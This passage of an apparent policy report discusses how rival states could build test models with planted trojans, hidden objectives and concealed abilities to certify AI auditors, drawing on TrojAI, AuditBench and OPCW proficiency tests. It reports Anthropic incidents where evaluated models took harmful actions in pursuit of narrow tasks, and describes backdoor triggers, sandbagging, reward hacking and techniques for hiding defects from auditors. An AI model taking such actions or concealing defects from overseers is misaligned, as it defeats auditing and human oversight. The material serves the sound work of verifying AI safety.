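The holdout set helped NIST catch this kind of learning, because a team that had extracted answers from the test set would do worse on models for which it had received no scores. Reese and colleagues found no such gap in the fourth-round submissions they examined, although detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones. A certification test can avoid the problem more simply by giving each team only one score, at the end.

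The choice of score also affected what the teams worked on. NIST first used cross-entropy, which has no upper limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities they reported instead of improving detection. NIST eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. This rewards good ranking, but a government cannot use it to predict how many false alarms the auditor's actual verdicts will include. The Brier score, whose penalty cannot exceed 1, seems a better starting point for certification, alongside separate counts of misses and false alarms.

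TrojAI's rounds used fewer models as the models grew larger. A round on language models in April 2024 had 12 public models, 12 secret ones and no holdout set. If six of the 12 secret models had trojans, an auditor could find all six and still have a true miss rate of up to 39%, by the same 5% standard as before. TrojAI's largest models had only 9 billion parameters, and the programme did not cover reasoning models or AI agents. Its detectors also had an easier task than an auditor, since they only had to give the probability that a model had a trojan, not explain what the trojan did.

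### What old models reveal about new ones

Researchers often publish models with planted defects so that others can check and extend their work. AuditBench's 56 models are public, and Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, released some of the misbehaving models they trained at the UK AI Security Institute. This is a problem for a secret test. A tool trained on AuditBench may become very good at recognising its 14 behaviours without getting better at finding anything else, and an auditor who used it would do well on any test that repeated those behaviours.

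New behaviours do not entirely solve this, because tools can also learn a builder's methods. TrojAI's detectors worked well despite changes in model type and source data, but they were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Reese and colleagues infer that teams put much of their effort into tuning detectors to each round. To encourage more general methods, NIST gradually published fewer examples, in some rounds only one clean model and one with a trojan.

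The rules for accepting test models can also become recognisable. In the April 2024 round, a model with trojans qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams ranked the test models perfectly. The evaluators then tried those teams' best detectors on 12 models that had missed the threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of change had made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

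If a certification test requires its defects to appear at a very high minimum rate, auditors may also learn to look only for defects that appear almost every time. A builder could instead set a modest minimum and vary the rate above it.

Even the layout of the training examples can affect how easy a trojan is to detect. Reese and colleagues tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could tell when a trojan was active in a language model. The best ROC-AUC scores averaged 0.998 when the examples always put the unwanted response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when they put it at a random later point. A builder may not think of this layout as part of the defect, but a rival who had seen the builder's earlier models could learn to look for it.

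### Comparing a test model with its base

An auditor with access to a model's weights may not need to know anything about the builder. If the builder started from an open-weight model, the auditor can download the original and follow four steps to look for the changes.

1. Identify the base. The number and size of the layers, together with the vocabulary, usually narrow the choice to a few public models.
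2. Subtract the weights. If the base model's weights are *W*₀ and the test model's are *W*, the auditor calculates *D* = *W* − *W*₀. A builder who fine-tuned only the defective models has left *D* = 0 in every clean control, so the auditor can sort the whole set without asking a single question.
3. If every model has changed, compare the size and location of the changes. Defective models may stand out because they had more training, or training that altered different layers.
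4. Give the same text to the test model and the original, and study where their answers or internal activity diverge, since fine-tuning leaves traces there.

Reese and colleagues write that fine-tuning many TrojAI models from a single source made trojans significantly easier to detect, because a detector could look for odd behaviour in how each model differed from the source. NIST therefore trained models from scratch where it could, which gave each one a very different set of weights. It had to fine-tune language models because training even small ones from scratch took too much computing power, and builders of frontier-scale test models will have to do the same.

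The basic remedy is to fine-tune the clean controls too, with the same number of examples and the same training settings as the defective models, but with harmless examples in place of those that teach the defect. With AuditBench's transcript method, for example, 3,000 conversations that show a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, could replace the 3,000 that show the defect, while the ordinary conversations stay the same. The difference *D* is then nonzero for every model, and its size should reveal little about whether the model is defective.

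Auditors can still take the fourth step, because the habit and the defect both leave traces. But they now have to work out which change is harmful, a skill they would need in a real audit. The comparison is unfair only when it shows which models the builder changed but nothing about the defect.

Building the test models from an unpublished base model would give only limited protection. The company that owns the base could give it to its own country's auditors, who would then have an advantage over everyone else. Auditors without the base could also estimate it by averaging the test models. In the average of ten models from the same base, each model's individual changes shrink to a tenth of their size, so subtracting the average from one model leaves most of what is particular to it. A builder would need to use several bases or give each team only one or two models from each base.

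Some tools for a public base model also work on its descendants. When Anthropic repeated its hidden-objective experiment on a Llama model, simple questioning did not expose the objective. But a component of the original Llama's internal activity related to reinforcement learning was active when the altered model exploited the reward model's supposed errors. Anthropic did not test whether this clue would have helped auditors find the objective.

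The organiser could avoid most of these problems by letting auditors question the models without seeing the weights. But a government could then learn little from the scores about how the same auditors perform when they have the weights, so the test should give auditors the same access that the agreement allows in real audits.

### Why human auditors are harder to seal off

NIST could isolate TrojAI's detectors because they were finished programs. A detector ran, produced a number and stopped, and NIST could then erase the machine. A human auditor decides what to try next after seeing the last result, may need new software halfway through, and often wants to consult a colleague. Any connection used to get software or reach colleagues could also leak information about the test models. Without any connections, the auditor would not be working under real audit conditions.

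The organiser also cannot erase what people remember. Anthropic kept its auditing teams blind to the hidden objective while they investigated, but once they knew it, they could not repeat the test blind. Answers can leak even when the gap between candidates is short. During the 2003 exercise at Y-12, the order of the remaining attacks was supposed to be secret, but it spread among the guards after the first attack. Teams in an international test should therefore work at the same time or receive different models.

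An AI agent that audits without human help looks more like a TrojAI detector, but it is often built on a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers. Each question to the test model, and each answer, would pass through the developer, which may be based in one of the rival states. To prevent this, the organiser would have to run the agent's underlying model on its own machines, and the developer would have to trust the organiser with the weights.

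Governments may be just as protective of their auditors' tools. TrojAI's teams gave their software to NIST, but Chinese and American teams would be unlikely to give their best methods to a referee from the other country. One compromise is to run the tests at a sealed site in a third country. Auditors would bring their own computers and leave them there until the answer key is public. Inspectors from both sides would watch the equipment but not the screens. This would protect the tools and delay leaks from the computers, though people could still talk about the test models after going home.

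### Single use and reserves

The simplest protection is to use each test model only once. This stops candidates from passing on answers that will matter later. Once a test is over, the organiser can also publish the models and the key so that outsiders can check the scores. The main drawback is the cost of building replacements. Single use also does not protect against leaks before or during the test, and a replacement from the same builder may be recognisable for the reasons above.

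Every set of test models should include a reserve of similar models that no candidate has seen. As with the PCAOB's replacement inspections, a much lower score on the reserve than on the main set would suggest that somebody had known the answers. The organiser has to build the reserve at the same time as the main set. If it waits until a suspicious score appears, the candidate will say, perhaps correctly, that the new models are harder.

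### Splitting the secret

With split custody, no single person or office holds the whole answer key. Suppose the key for eight models is 10110010, where 1 means defective and 0 means clean. The builder tosses a coin eight times and records the results as 01101001. It then writes a third string, 11011011, with a 1 wherever the coin tosses differ from the key and a 0 wherever they match. One state keeps the coin tosses and the other keeps the third string. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but anyone who has both can recover it by comparing them in the same way. If a custodian loses a string or refuses to produce it, the key cannot be recovered, so the parties would want a scheme in which any two of three custodians can recover it.

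These measures protect the written record, but the people who trained the models still know what is in them. To limit what each person can reveal, the organiser can split the work among groups that do not see each other's models, and have a separate office choose and renumber the models for the test. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of leaking, independently of the others. If one group builds everything, the whole test has a 5% chance of leaking. With five groups, the chance that at least one leaks rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but each leak exposes only a fifth of the models, and the chance that all five groups leak is less than one in a million.

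The groups are hard to treat as independent if they work for the same government, because it could order all of them to reveal what they know. Splitting the work therefore protects much better against a disgruntled or careless individual than against a state that has decided to cheat.

### Committing to the answer key

A builder might also be tempted to change the answer key after reading the reports. A cryptographic commitment prevents this while keeping the key secret during the test. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string. The procedure could work as follows.

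1. Before the test, the builder writes the answer key, adds a long random number and publishes the hash of the two together. It also publishes a hash of each model's weights so that nobody can swap the models later.
2. The auditors examine the models and deliver their final reports to the referee.
3. The builder publishes the answer key and the random number. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one from before the test.

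If the trigger recorded in the key is a certain dam and a rival's auditor finds it, the builder cannot fail the auditor by claiming that the trigger was a bridge, because changing the key would change its hash. This works only if the key is precise. If the defect were recorded only as "gives bad advice", the builder could still argue about what counted as finding it.

The random number stops auditors from guessing the key. If the key recorded only whether each of 20 models was defective or clean, there would be just over a million (2²⁰) possible keys, and an ordinary computer could quickly hash them all and find the match. Adding a 256-bit random number makes this search infeasible.

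A commitment does not stop leaks, because a builder can publish the hash and still give its own auditors the answers. It also does not prove that the key is correct. A builder could plant a defect in a model that the key lists as clean, and a rival auditor who found it would appear to have raised a false alarm. The hash would show only that the builder wrote the false key before the test. Independent checkers might find the defect, but they cannot prove that a model has none, for the same reason that auditors cannot prove this about a real model.

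A builder could also refuse to reveal the key if it dislikes the result, so it should deposit the key and the random number with the custodians before the test begins.

### Drawing from a common pool

Two rival states might hope to get round the problem of insiders by mixing their models. Suppose each puts 20 in a pool, and a referee draws 8 of the 40 at random for one state's auditors to examine. If that state has told its auditors about its own 20 models, the test is safe only when all eight come from the other side. The chance of that is

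C(20,8) / C(40,8) = 125,970 / 76,904,685 ≈ 0.16%,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. On average, four of the eight will be models that the auditors already know about, and there is an 88% chance of at least three. A team that can correctly judge only half the models it has never heard of would score 75% on average, since it would get its own side's four right and two of the others.

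Random drawing therefore helps only if the referee excludes models built by an auditor's own side from that auditor's score. The referee should also fix the number of models that count, because a random draw might otherwise leave only two or three to score. Each state then in effect builds the test for the other's auditors, with the advantages and temptations that brings.

Models built by the auditors' own side could still serve as an unscored check for leaks. A team that judges these correctly but fails on the rival's models has probably had help, unless the rival's models are harder. Eight models, four from each side, are too few to be sure. If the two halves are equally hard and a team without help judges four models correctly, the chance that all four are its own side's is 1 in 70. If it judges five correctly, the chance that they include all four of its own side's models is 1 in 14,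 which is weak grounds for accusing a government of cheating. Larger sets, repeated over several tests, would give stronger evidence.

### Containing the models

Builders also have to protect the models themselves. Someone who steals a test model's weights can study it for as long as they like and may work out the answers. They also get a model deliberately trained to behave badly, which at frontier scale might be capable. The weights therefore need at least the protection that the developer gives its unreleased models. That may be hard to provide at a site that both states can inspect.

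The other danger is that a test model does real harm during the test. A defect such as sabotage may appear only when the model has software to use and a task to carry out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, discusses two incidents involving models that the company was running without their usual cyber safeguards for evaluation. In one, it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which it had planted.

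Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. A builder should therefore not assume that a test model will do only what is in the answer key. The organiser should run test models on machines cut off from outside networks, replace email, code repositories and other services with simulations, and log everything the models do. TrojAI's virtual machines protected NIST's systems from the competitors' software, but an international test would also need a barrier around the models.

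The safest test models are those that cannot do much damage if they escape. For a test of whether auditors can find concealed abilities, a model can conceal its skill at chemistry homework just as well as knowledge of weapons. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes how to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules during a model's original training, so that the developer can switch them off. Only the company that trains the base model could do this. Auditors who find a defect in a model without dangerous knowledge might still miss the same defect in a model that has it.

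## A neutral international secretariat as builder

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, tests laboratories from countries that distrust one another, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Laboratories that do well enough may analyse samples from its inspections. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, has run these tests since the 1990s and is the closest existing counterpart to a neutral builder of AI test models, although it usually has someone else make the test samples.

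### One test from start to finish

In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) began its fifty-eighth test on environmental samples by inviting member states to nominate laboratories. It announced that a South Korean defence laboratory would prepare the samples and a Spanish laboratory would help evaluate the results. Twenty-five states nominated 32 laboratories, including these two and five that took part on a trial basis, without a score.

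The laboratory that prepares the samples adds treaty-related chemicals to ordinary materials. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a test from 2000 with samples of water, soil and an extract from a wipe. Fuel oil in the soil and polyethylene glycols in the water made the added chemicals harder to identify, much as distractors do in an AI audit. Each sample came with a blank, the same material without the added chemicals. The blanks were labelled, unlike the clean controls in an AI test, so the laboratories knew which samples were clean.

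Preparing test samples is slow. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which designed and shipped the samples for the fifty-sixth test, spent months checking their quality, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

The South Korean laboratory was due to ship its samples directly to the participants on 24 October. Participants have 15 calendar days from the arrival of the samples to analyse them and report. The OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998) sets out what happens to the reports:

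1. A laboratory must support each identification with at least two different analytical techniques and attach the data. It cannot correct or add to its report after the deadline.
2. The Secretariat replaces the laboratories' names with codes before the evaluators see the reports. It also asks participants to write in English and leave out anything else that would identify them.
3. The evaluating laboratory, which has analysed the samples itself and knows their contents, checks each identification and the evidence for it.
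4. The Secretariat decides whether the test was sound. The samples must have been uniform, with the chemicals at the agreed concentrations and no more decay than the test scenario allows.
5. Participants can comment on a preliminary report before the results become final.

In the fifty-eighth test, participants discussed the preliminary results in February 2026 and then had two weeks to object. The OPCW (2026) published the grades in March, along with the names of the seven added chemicals. Of the 25 regular participants, twelve got an A for proving that all seven were present, eight got a B for proving six, three got a C and two got a D. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them. A referee for AI auditors could be equally strict about unproved claims.

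The procedure also covers substances that nobody added on purpose. It separates the added chemicals from their impurities and breakdown products, which do not count towards the score, and from irrelevant chemicals and false positives. Reporting even one false positive means failing the test. An AI referee could similarly leave real but unplanted faults out of the score and penalise only reports of faults that do not exist. However, experts can work out what an added chemical might turn into, while nobody can list in advance all the side effects of fine-tuning.

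### From grades to a certificate

To earn the OPCW's certificate as a "designated laboratory", a laboratory must have recognised accreditation for the relevant kind of analysis and have taken at least three of the last five tests. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. After that it must normally take a test every calendar year. If it does poorly, it can be suspended or lose its status, and in either case it stops receiving real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 states as of March 2026, four of them suspended.

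How demanding is the rule of three As, or two As and a B? If each test contains seven chemicals, it allows at most one miss in 21. A laboratory that proves each chemical with probability *q*, independently of the others, gets through all three tests with probability

*q*²¹ + 21*q*²⁰(1 − *q*).

That is about 36% if *q* is 90%, and about 93% if *q* is 98%. The rule therefore turns away most laboratories that miss one chemical in ten. But by the 5% standard used earlier for perfect scores, a laboratory that misses one chemical in 21 could still have a true miss rate as high as about 21%. An AI scheme that copied the rule would need more defects in each test to show that an auditor's miss rate is lower than that.

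The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* also allow it to count a laboratory's work on real samples towards keeping its status. The designers of an AI scheme should be wary of copying this, because they cannot tell from a real audit what the auditor missed.

### National laboratories do most of the building

The Secretariat organises the tests, but it relies on volunteers to prepare the samples and evaluate the reports. The schedule that the OPCW (2025) issued in October 2025 names these laboratories for 2026 and 2027:

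| Test | Samples due out | Prepares the samples | Evaluates the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental 59 | April 2026 | Belgium | China |
| Environmental 60 | October 2026 | Norway | United States (Lawrence Livermore) |
| Environmental 61 | April 2027 | No volunteer | No volunteer |
| Environmental 62 | October 2027 | No volunteer | Finland |
| Biomedical 11 | February 2026 | United Kingdom | China |
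| Biomedical 12 | February 2027 | No volunteer | No volunteer |

Five of the six places for the three tests due in 2027 were empty. The schedule includes a call for volunteers, and some may have come forward since.

The Secretariat's own laboratory can prepare the samples if nobody volunteers. It prepared the fifty-second test, which Lawrence Livermore evaluated (OPCW, 2023). In another test, the OPCW's laboratory made the samples and a Chinese military laboratory evaluated the reports from Livermore and 21 other laboratories, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. An AI secretariat that relied on volunteers would need a similar fallback, or a state could stop certification by declining to help.

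Under the OPCW (1997) rules, a laboratory that assists with a test by preparing samples or evaluating reports gets an A for that test if it does the work properly. It must analyse the samples, but it cannot take the same test as an ordinary participant. It may count an A earned this way for only one of its last three tests.

An AI scheme could attract builders in the same way, by giving their country's auditors credit towards a certificate. But each credit would replace evidence of how well those auditors can audit. With one A for assistance, a laboratory could pass after proving the presence of 13 of 14 chemicals in its other two tests, a result compatible with a true miss rate of about 30%. The credit makes even less sense for AI, because the engineers who plant defects may not be the people who look for them. A fee or a reduced contribution would be a safer reward.

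The OPCW's rule against taking one's own test applies to laboratories and does not mention states. As written, it would let a country with two laboratories prepare a test in one and have the other take it. That may be tolerable in chemistry, but in an AI test the same gap would let a government tell its auditors the answers. The rule for AI tests should therefore exclude every auditor who works for the builder's state.

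The laboratories and their governments pay most of the costs. The OPCW's *Proficiency Testing Leading to Certification of Designated Laboratories* (1997) makes the Secretariat responsible for preparation and evaluation, but allows it to contract out either task or have a member state do it free of charge. Participating laboratories or their states pay for taking part, including preparation and evaluation where applicable. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the samples for the sixteenth test in 2004, and its *Results of LLNL's Participation in the 16th OPCW Proficiency Test* records that the US Department of Energy paid for the work. Livermore agreed the scenario and the chemicals with the OPCW in advance, so the Secretariat knew what the samples contained even though it had not made them.

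### Who checks the organiser

The Raad voor Accreditatie, a Dutch accreditation body, has accredited the OPCW's laboratory to run these tests under ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency test providers. The standard covers confidentiality, collusion and subcontracting, among other topics. The OPCW's own rules show more concretely what these mean in practice.

The Secretariat codes the reports and does not tell participants what the samples contain until the test is over, although it publishes the results by name. Excluding assisting laboratories and setting a common deadline make collusion harder. The Secretariat remains responsible for work it contracts out, and the laboratory doing that work must have an "open and transparent" relationship with the participants. In an AI test, the auditors should know who built the models but should communicate with the builders only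 through the secretariat until scoring is over.

An AI secretariat could seek accreditation under the same standard. Accreditation would give states an outside opinion on whether the secretariat follows its own procedures, and some protection against careless work. But the accreditation body would still need specialists to judge whether the test models were any good, and a routine inspection is unlikely to catch an official who leaks the answers to a government.

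### What a secretariat would need for AI

A chemical laboratory can buy or make the substances it adds to a sample, but an AI secretariat would need engineers who can plant defects that other specialists struggle to find. Most of these engineers work for AI companies or national institutes. In the British sandbagging game, three or four builders produced five models. A certification test needs dozens of models, plus a reserve, so even with reusable software a secretariat would need a sizeable permanent team.

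The secretariat could borrow staff from companies and governments, but they might later return to colleagues who audit models and take secrets with them, as the official KPMG hired did. Banning these staff from working for any candidate until the test is over and the organiser has published the answer key would protect that test. Former builders could still describe the secretariat's usual methods, so the team would have to vary them.

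The secretariat would also need computers to train and store the models and run the tests. Renting them from a commercial cloud would put the weights and training data, and with them the answer key, on a company's machines. A sealed computing centre of its own would be safer, but the secretariat would still have to buy the chips and persuade both powers that nobody had tampered with them.

A secretariat can use one set of models to test many candidates at the same time. The OPCW makes a new physical sample for every test participant, but a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. Extra candidates would still need more computing power and supervision. This favours a central builder if, say, twenty states want certified auditors, but most of the saving disappears if only two do.

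The base model is the hardest thing to obtain. If the test model must be frontier-scale, the secretariat has to use an open-weight model or persuade a company to donate one.

The secretariat could use open-weight models without a donor's permission, and both powers could study them before the test. It could build half its test models from an American model, such as Meta's Llama, and half from a Chinese one, such as Alibaba's Qwen, so that neither side's auditors would be more familiar with the set as a whole. Matching controls would limit what candidates could learn from the public originals. However, the strongest models may not be open-weight, and a certificate earned on weaker models would be doubtful evidence that an auditor could find defects in stronger ones, where they may be better hidden.

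A model donated by a company could be much closer to those that the auditors will examine under the agreement. But the company would probably want to keep the weights and do the fine-tuning on its own premises, where its staff might see the training examples and learn what the secretariat had planted. To prevent this, the secretariat would have to take the weights away or train the model on site using machines that the company could not read. The company would bear the loss if the weights leaked, and it might withdraw the model at an awkward moment.

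A donor could still secretly give the base model to its own country's auditors. That wouldn't help them if the secretariat tested American auditors on models from a Chinese donor and Chinese auditors on models from an American one. The test would also resemble their real work, in which each side would examine the other's models. A donor would have little reason to help the other side's auditors, but it might supply a model with hidden faults so that auditors who found them would seem to be raising false alarms. The secretariat would have to audit the donated model first, and it might miss the faults.

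The two groups would then take different tests. A pass mark of 80% might be easier to reach on one base than the other, so neither side could fairly compare raw scores. The secretariat could give both sets to experienced auditors from third countries beforehand and adjust the mix of defects until those auditors found the two sets about equally hard.

### How neutral would it be?

The staff who know the answer key would be citizens of particular countries. Hiring American and Chinese engineers would give both governments possible sources inside the secretariat, but excluding them would mean losing much of the world's expertise. Engineers from third countries might also leak the answer key, because their governments have allies and they may hope to work for American or Chinese companies later.

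The OPCW has dealt with some smaller conflicts of this kind by keeping people out of particular jobs. In the test from 2000, its laboratory also analysed the samples unofficially, to understand the difficulties participants would face. Konopski and colleagues write that the laboratory left out the senior chemist who would normally have taken part, because he had watched the samples being prepared. Excluding people works when everyone knows who has seen the answers, but it does not help against an official who is secretly working for a government.

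Infiltration would be especially harmful if only one side managed it. Its auditors would get excellent scores, the rival's would get ordinary ones, and both results would carry the secretariat's name. The rival might then trust reports from auditors who had learned only the answers. Retesting with reserve models could expose this, unless the infiltrator had leaked those too. The secretariat could have separate groups build the main set and the reserve, in different places and without access to each other's work.

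Donors could influence the test without seeing the key. A country that supplies most of the engineers or computing power may object to a proposed pass mark or to defects that embarrass its companies. The secretariat will know that it could lose that country's support if it refuses. Having several donors would help, as would a rule that no donor can choose the defects or withdraw support during a test.

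Supporters of a secretariat can reply that the OPCW's tests work without neutral builders. Many of the laboratories that prepare and evaluate the tests belong to defence ministries or armed forces. The United States has entered laboratories in tests that a Chinese military laboratory evaluated, and in the spring of 2026 Chinese evaluators were due to judge reports on samples from Belgium, a member of NATO. States may accept this because no country does the same job every time, the reports are anonymous, and participants can challenge their grades. If so, an AI secretariat could employ engineers with national loyalties, provided its rules gave each of them little opportunity to act on those loyalties.

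Much of this reply is convincing, but chemical results are easier to check than AI results. Once the OPCW has named an added chemical, a laboratory that missed it can obtain a reference sample and compare it with the test sample. After an AI test, the organiser can publish the models, and auditors can confirm that the planted defects are there. But they cannot confirm that a clean control was clean, so a state whose auditors raised several false alarms could keep claiming that they had found real defects.

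A bad grade would also have greater consequences under an AI agreement. A chemical laboratory that gets a D must explain its mistakes before it takes another test, and inspectors can use other laboratories. If an AI agreement had only a few certified teams, failing one might leave a state unable to examine its rival's models for months. Governments would probably put more pressure on the secretariat over a grade than they put on the OPCW.

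### Third parties and rival inspectors

In the wider literature on checking AI agreements, states face a related choice between having a third party do the checking and inspecting each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. One uses network taps that the parties have vetted together, and the project's list of open technical problems includes building small computing clusters that the parties can physically secure together. A country that has examined such equipment itself has less need to trust an international official.

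Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power and expose secrets. They suggest that if a checking mechanism can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. By the same logic, a secretariat should not be able to withdraw a certificate alone, or copy a donated model without the donor's consent. They also note that third parties would find national intelligence agencies' reports harder to verify, which is a weakness of leaving the checking to the rivals themselves. Finland or Kenya, for example, has little reason to accept an American claim about a Chinese model just because it is official.

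The case for having the United States and China build the test models themselves is that each knows its own interests and can watch the other. A secretariat would add a third organisation that either power might infiltrate, and its officials would suffer less than either power if a bad auditor were certified. If Washington and Beijing trust only what their own engineers have seen, the secretariat's approval would give them no further assurance.

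The case for a third party is that if both governments inspect the answer key before the test, both could pass it to their auditors. Equipment such as a network tap doesn't have this problem, because both sides can take it apart before they use it and it will work just as well afterwards. Someone other than the candidates' governments therefore has to hold the key, and a secretariat is an obvious choice. The two governments would then have to rely on it during the test and check its work afterwards, when the organiser publishes the models and the key.

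This argument is weaker if each power builds only the test for the other's auditors, because neither wants to give its rival the answers. But each power then has a motive to make its test too hard, and a third party would still be useful for settling disputes. There is therefore a stronger case for a secretariat as referee than as builder. A referee is also cheaper to staff, because checking and scoring models takes fewer people than making them.

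A secretariat also gives third states a way to take part. Any laboratory in an OPCW member state can work towards designation, and the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes preparatory tests, training and a programme that pairs less experienced laboratories with stronger ones. Laboratories from Kenya and Tanzania took part in the fifty-eighth test on a trial basis. An AI secretariat could offer similar help to auditors from countries without frontier companies, who might later examine American and Chinese models on everyone's behalf. If only the United States and China run the test, their own auditors may be the only ones who ever qualify.

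### Who could host it

No international body is known to have both the mandate and the means to build AI test models. The newest candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Its stated aims include international cooperation and ensuring that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The report mentions no testing role, laboratory or supply of models.

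Its members could perhaps read a testing role into those aims, or add one later. Persuading the United States would be harder, because China proposed the organisation and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Washington is unlikely to accept an answer key kept there, whatever the staff's nationality, just as Beijing would be unlikely to accept a secretariat in California. If the organisation took on testing, it might do better to train only auditors from its member states and leave the models to an office in a country that both powers accept.

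The bodies with relevant technical experience, such as NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, belong to single governments. They could teach a secretariat a great deal, but they could not be the neutral builder in an agreement with China. The OPCW knows how to organise tests among rivals, but its treaty concerns chemical weapons and its chemists lack the skills to fine-tune language models. An AI secretariat could borrow the OPCW's procedures and perhaps some of its administrators.

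A new body would take time to set up even after governments had agreed to create it. The OPCW began practice exercises with biomedical samples in 2009 and held its first official biomedical test in 2016, after five exercises, according to CBRNE Central. For biological toxins, it organised seven exercises and one trial test between 2016 and 2024, and the OPCW (2026) still described the next test, which ended in March 2026, as a trial. If an AI secretariat took seven years, it would hold its first official test on models far more capable than its founders had planned for. Unscored trials with open-weight models could begin much earlier, before the powers agree on who certifies whom, and would show whether a mixed team can build models that both sides consider fair.

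## Joint teams from rival states as builders

Engineers from two rival states could build the test models together, each side watching the other throughout. Neither government would have to rely on a secretariat's account of what went into a model, because its own engineers would have seen it built. No such team is known to exist, so the procedure below is inferred from what a test requires, with the United States and China as the example.

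### How the team would work

1. The two governments agree on the kinds of defect to plant, such as sabotage of code or concealed skill at hacking. Each will ask for the faults it most fears in the other's models, and each can veto a defect that would force it to reveal secrets.
2. They choose a base model that neither side fears to share.
3. They pick a site, probably in a third country, and both inspect the building and its computers before work starts.
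4. Engineers work in mixed pairs. Nobody writes training examples, starts a training run or copies a file alone.
5. Each side checks every finished model separately against limits agreed in advance, for instance on how often the defect appears. If both accept the model, both sign a hash of its weights.
6. The team seals the answer key and hands the models to a referee, who renumbers them before the auditors arrive.

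The choice of base model would be politically awkward. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the accusation groundless. An American company that objects to Chinese firms collecting its model's answers is very unlikely to give the model's weights to a team that includes Chinese engineers. An open-weight model avoids the dispute because both sides already have it, although, as with a secretariat, the strongest models may not be open-weight.

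### What each side gains and gives away

Joint building helps most with the clean controls. A state whose auditors raised false alarms on these models will find it harder to dispute that the alarms were false if its own engineers read the training examples and watched the training. AuditBench used 6,000 conversations for some of its models, few enough for a small team to read them all. Some faults could still get through, because the base model may have its own and an engineer might slip in a few examples that only look harmless. Drawing the examples at random from a much larger set that both sides have approved would make such tampering harder.

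In return, each side shows the other how it plants, hides and finds defects. Techniques for hiding them are probably the most sensitive. A government that meant to break an agreement would want to know how to train a dangerous model not to reveal its defects when questioned, and which auditing tools would still detect them. The joint team would study both questions. It would also have to run auditing tools on its test models to measure how hard the defects are to find, so each side would learn what the other's tools miss.

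RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers the argument that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most American technical secrets anyway. It accepts that this is partly true, but warns that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The argument is stronger for planting defects than for most AI research, because AuditBench and similar projects have published their methods. A team that used only published methods would reveal little. But auditors could read the same papers, so they would probably find the planted defects more easily.

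President Donald Trump currently opposes sharing of this kind. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said after the September summit, according to AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). That month the US and Chinese governments also discussed a much simpler joint project, a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to jointly write guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures, either of which would be a smaller step than building models together.

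### Which parts of the work rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could harm a state: it could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against the latter two. Building test models would involve all four of these research areas. The matching in this table is an inference from their analysis.

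| Part of the joint work | Closest area | Judgement of Bucknall and colleagues | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules for accepting test models | Protocols | Easier | Little, if the rules record what both sides know |
| Checking that nobody has swapped a model | Verification mechanisms | Easier | Details of the other side's hardware |
| Sharing computers and training software | Infrastructure | Harder | Tools for building stronger models, and a chance to tamper |
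| Planting defects and measuring how hard they are to find | Evaluations | Harder | Techniques for drawing out hidden abilities |

The last row is the most sensitive. To confirm that a model is concealing an ability, the team has to get the model to use it, and techniques for doing this can also improve ordinary models. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

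They also warn of "verification backdoors", weaknesses that one partner secretly builds into a shared mechanism so it can pretend to comply. They suggest developing the mechanism in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. A joint team could do this with its training software and acceptance rules, but it could not publish the test models before the test. If an American engineer trained a model to describe its defect whenever someone typed a certain phrase, only the Chinese engineers would have a chance to notice.

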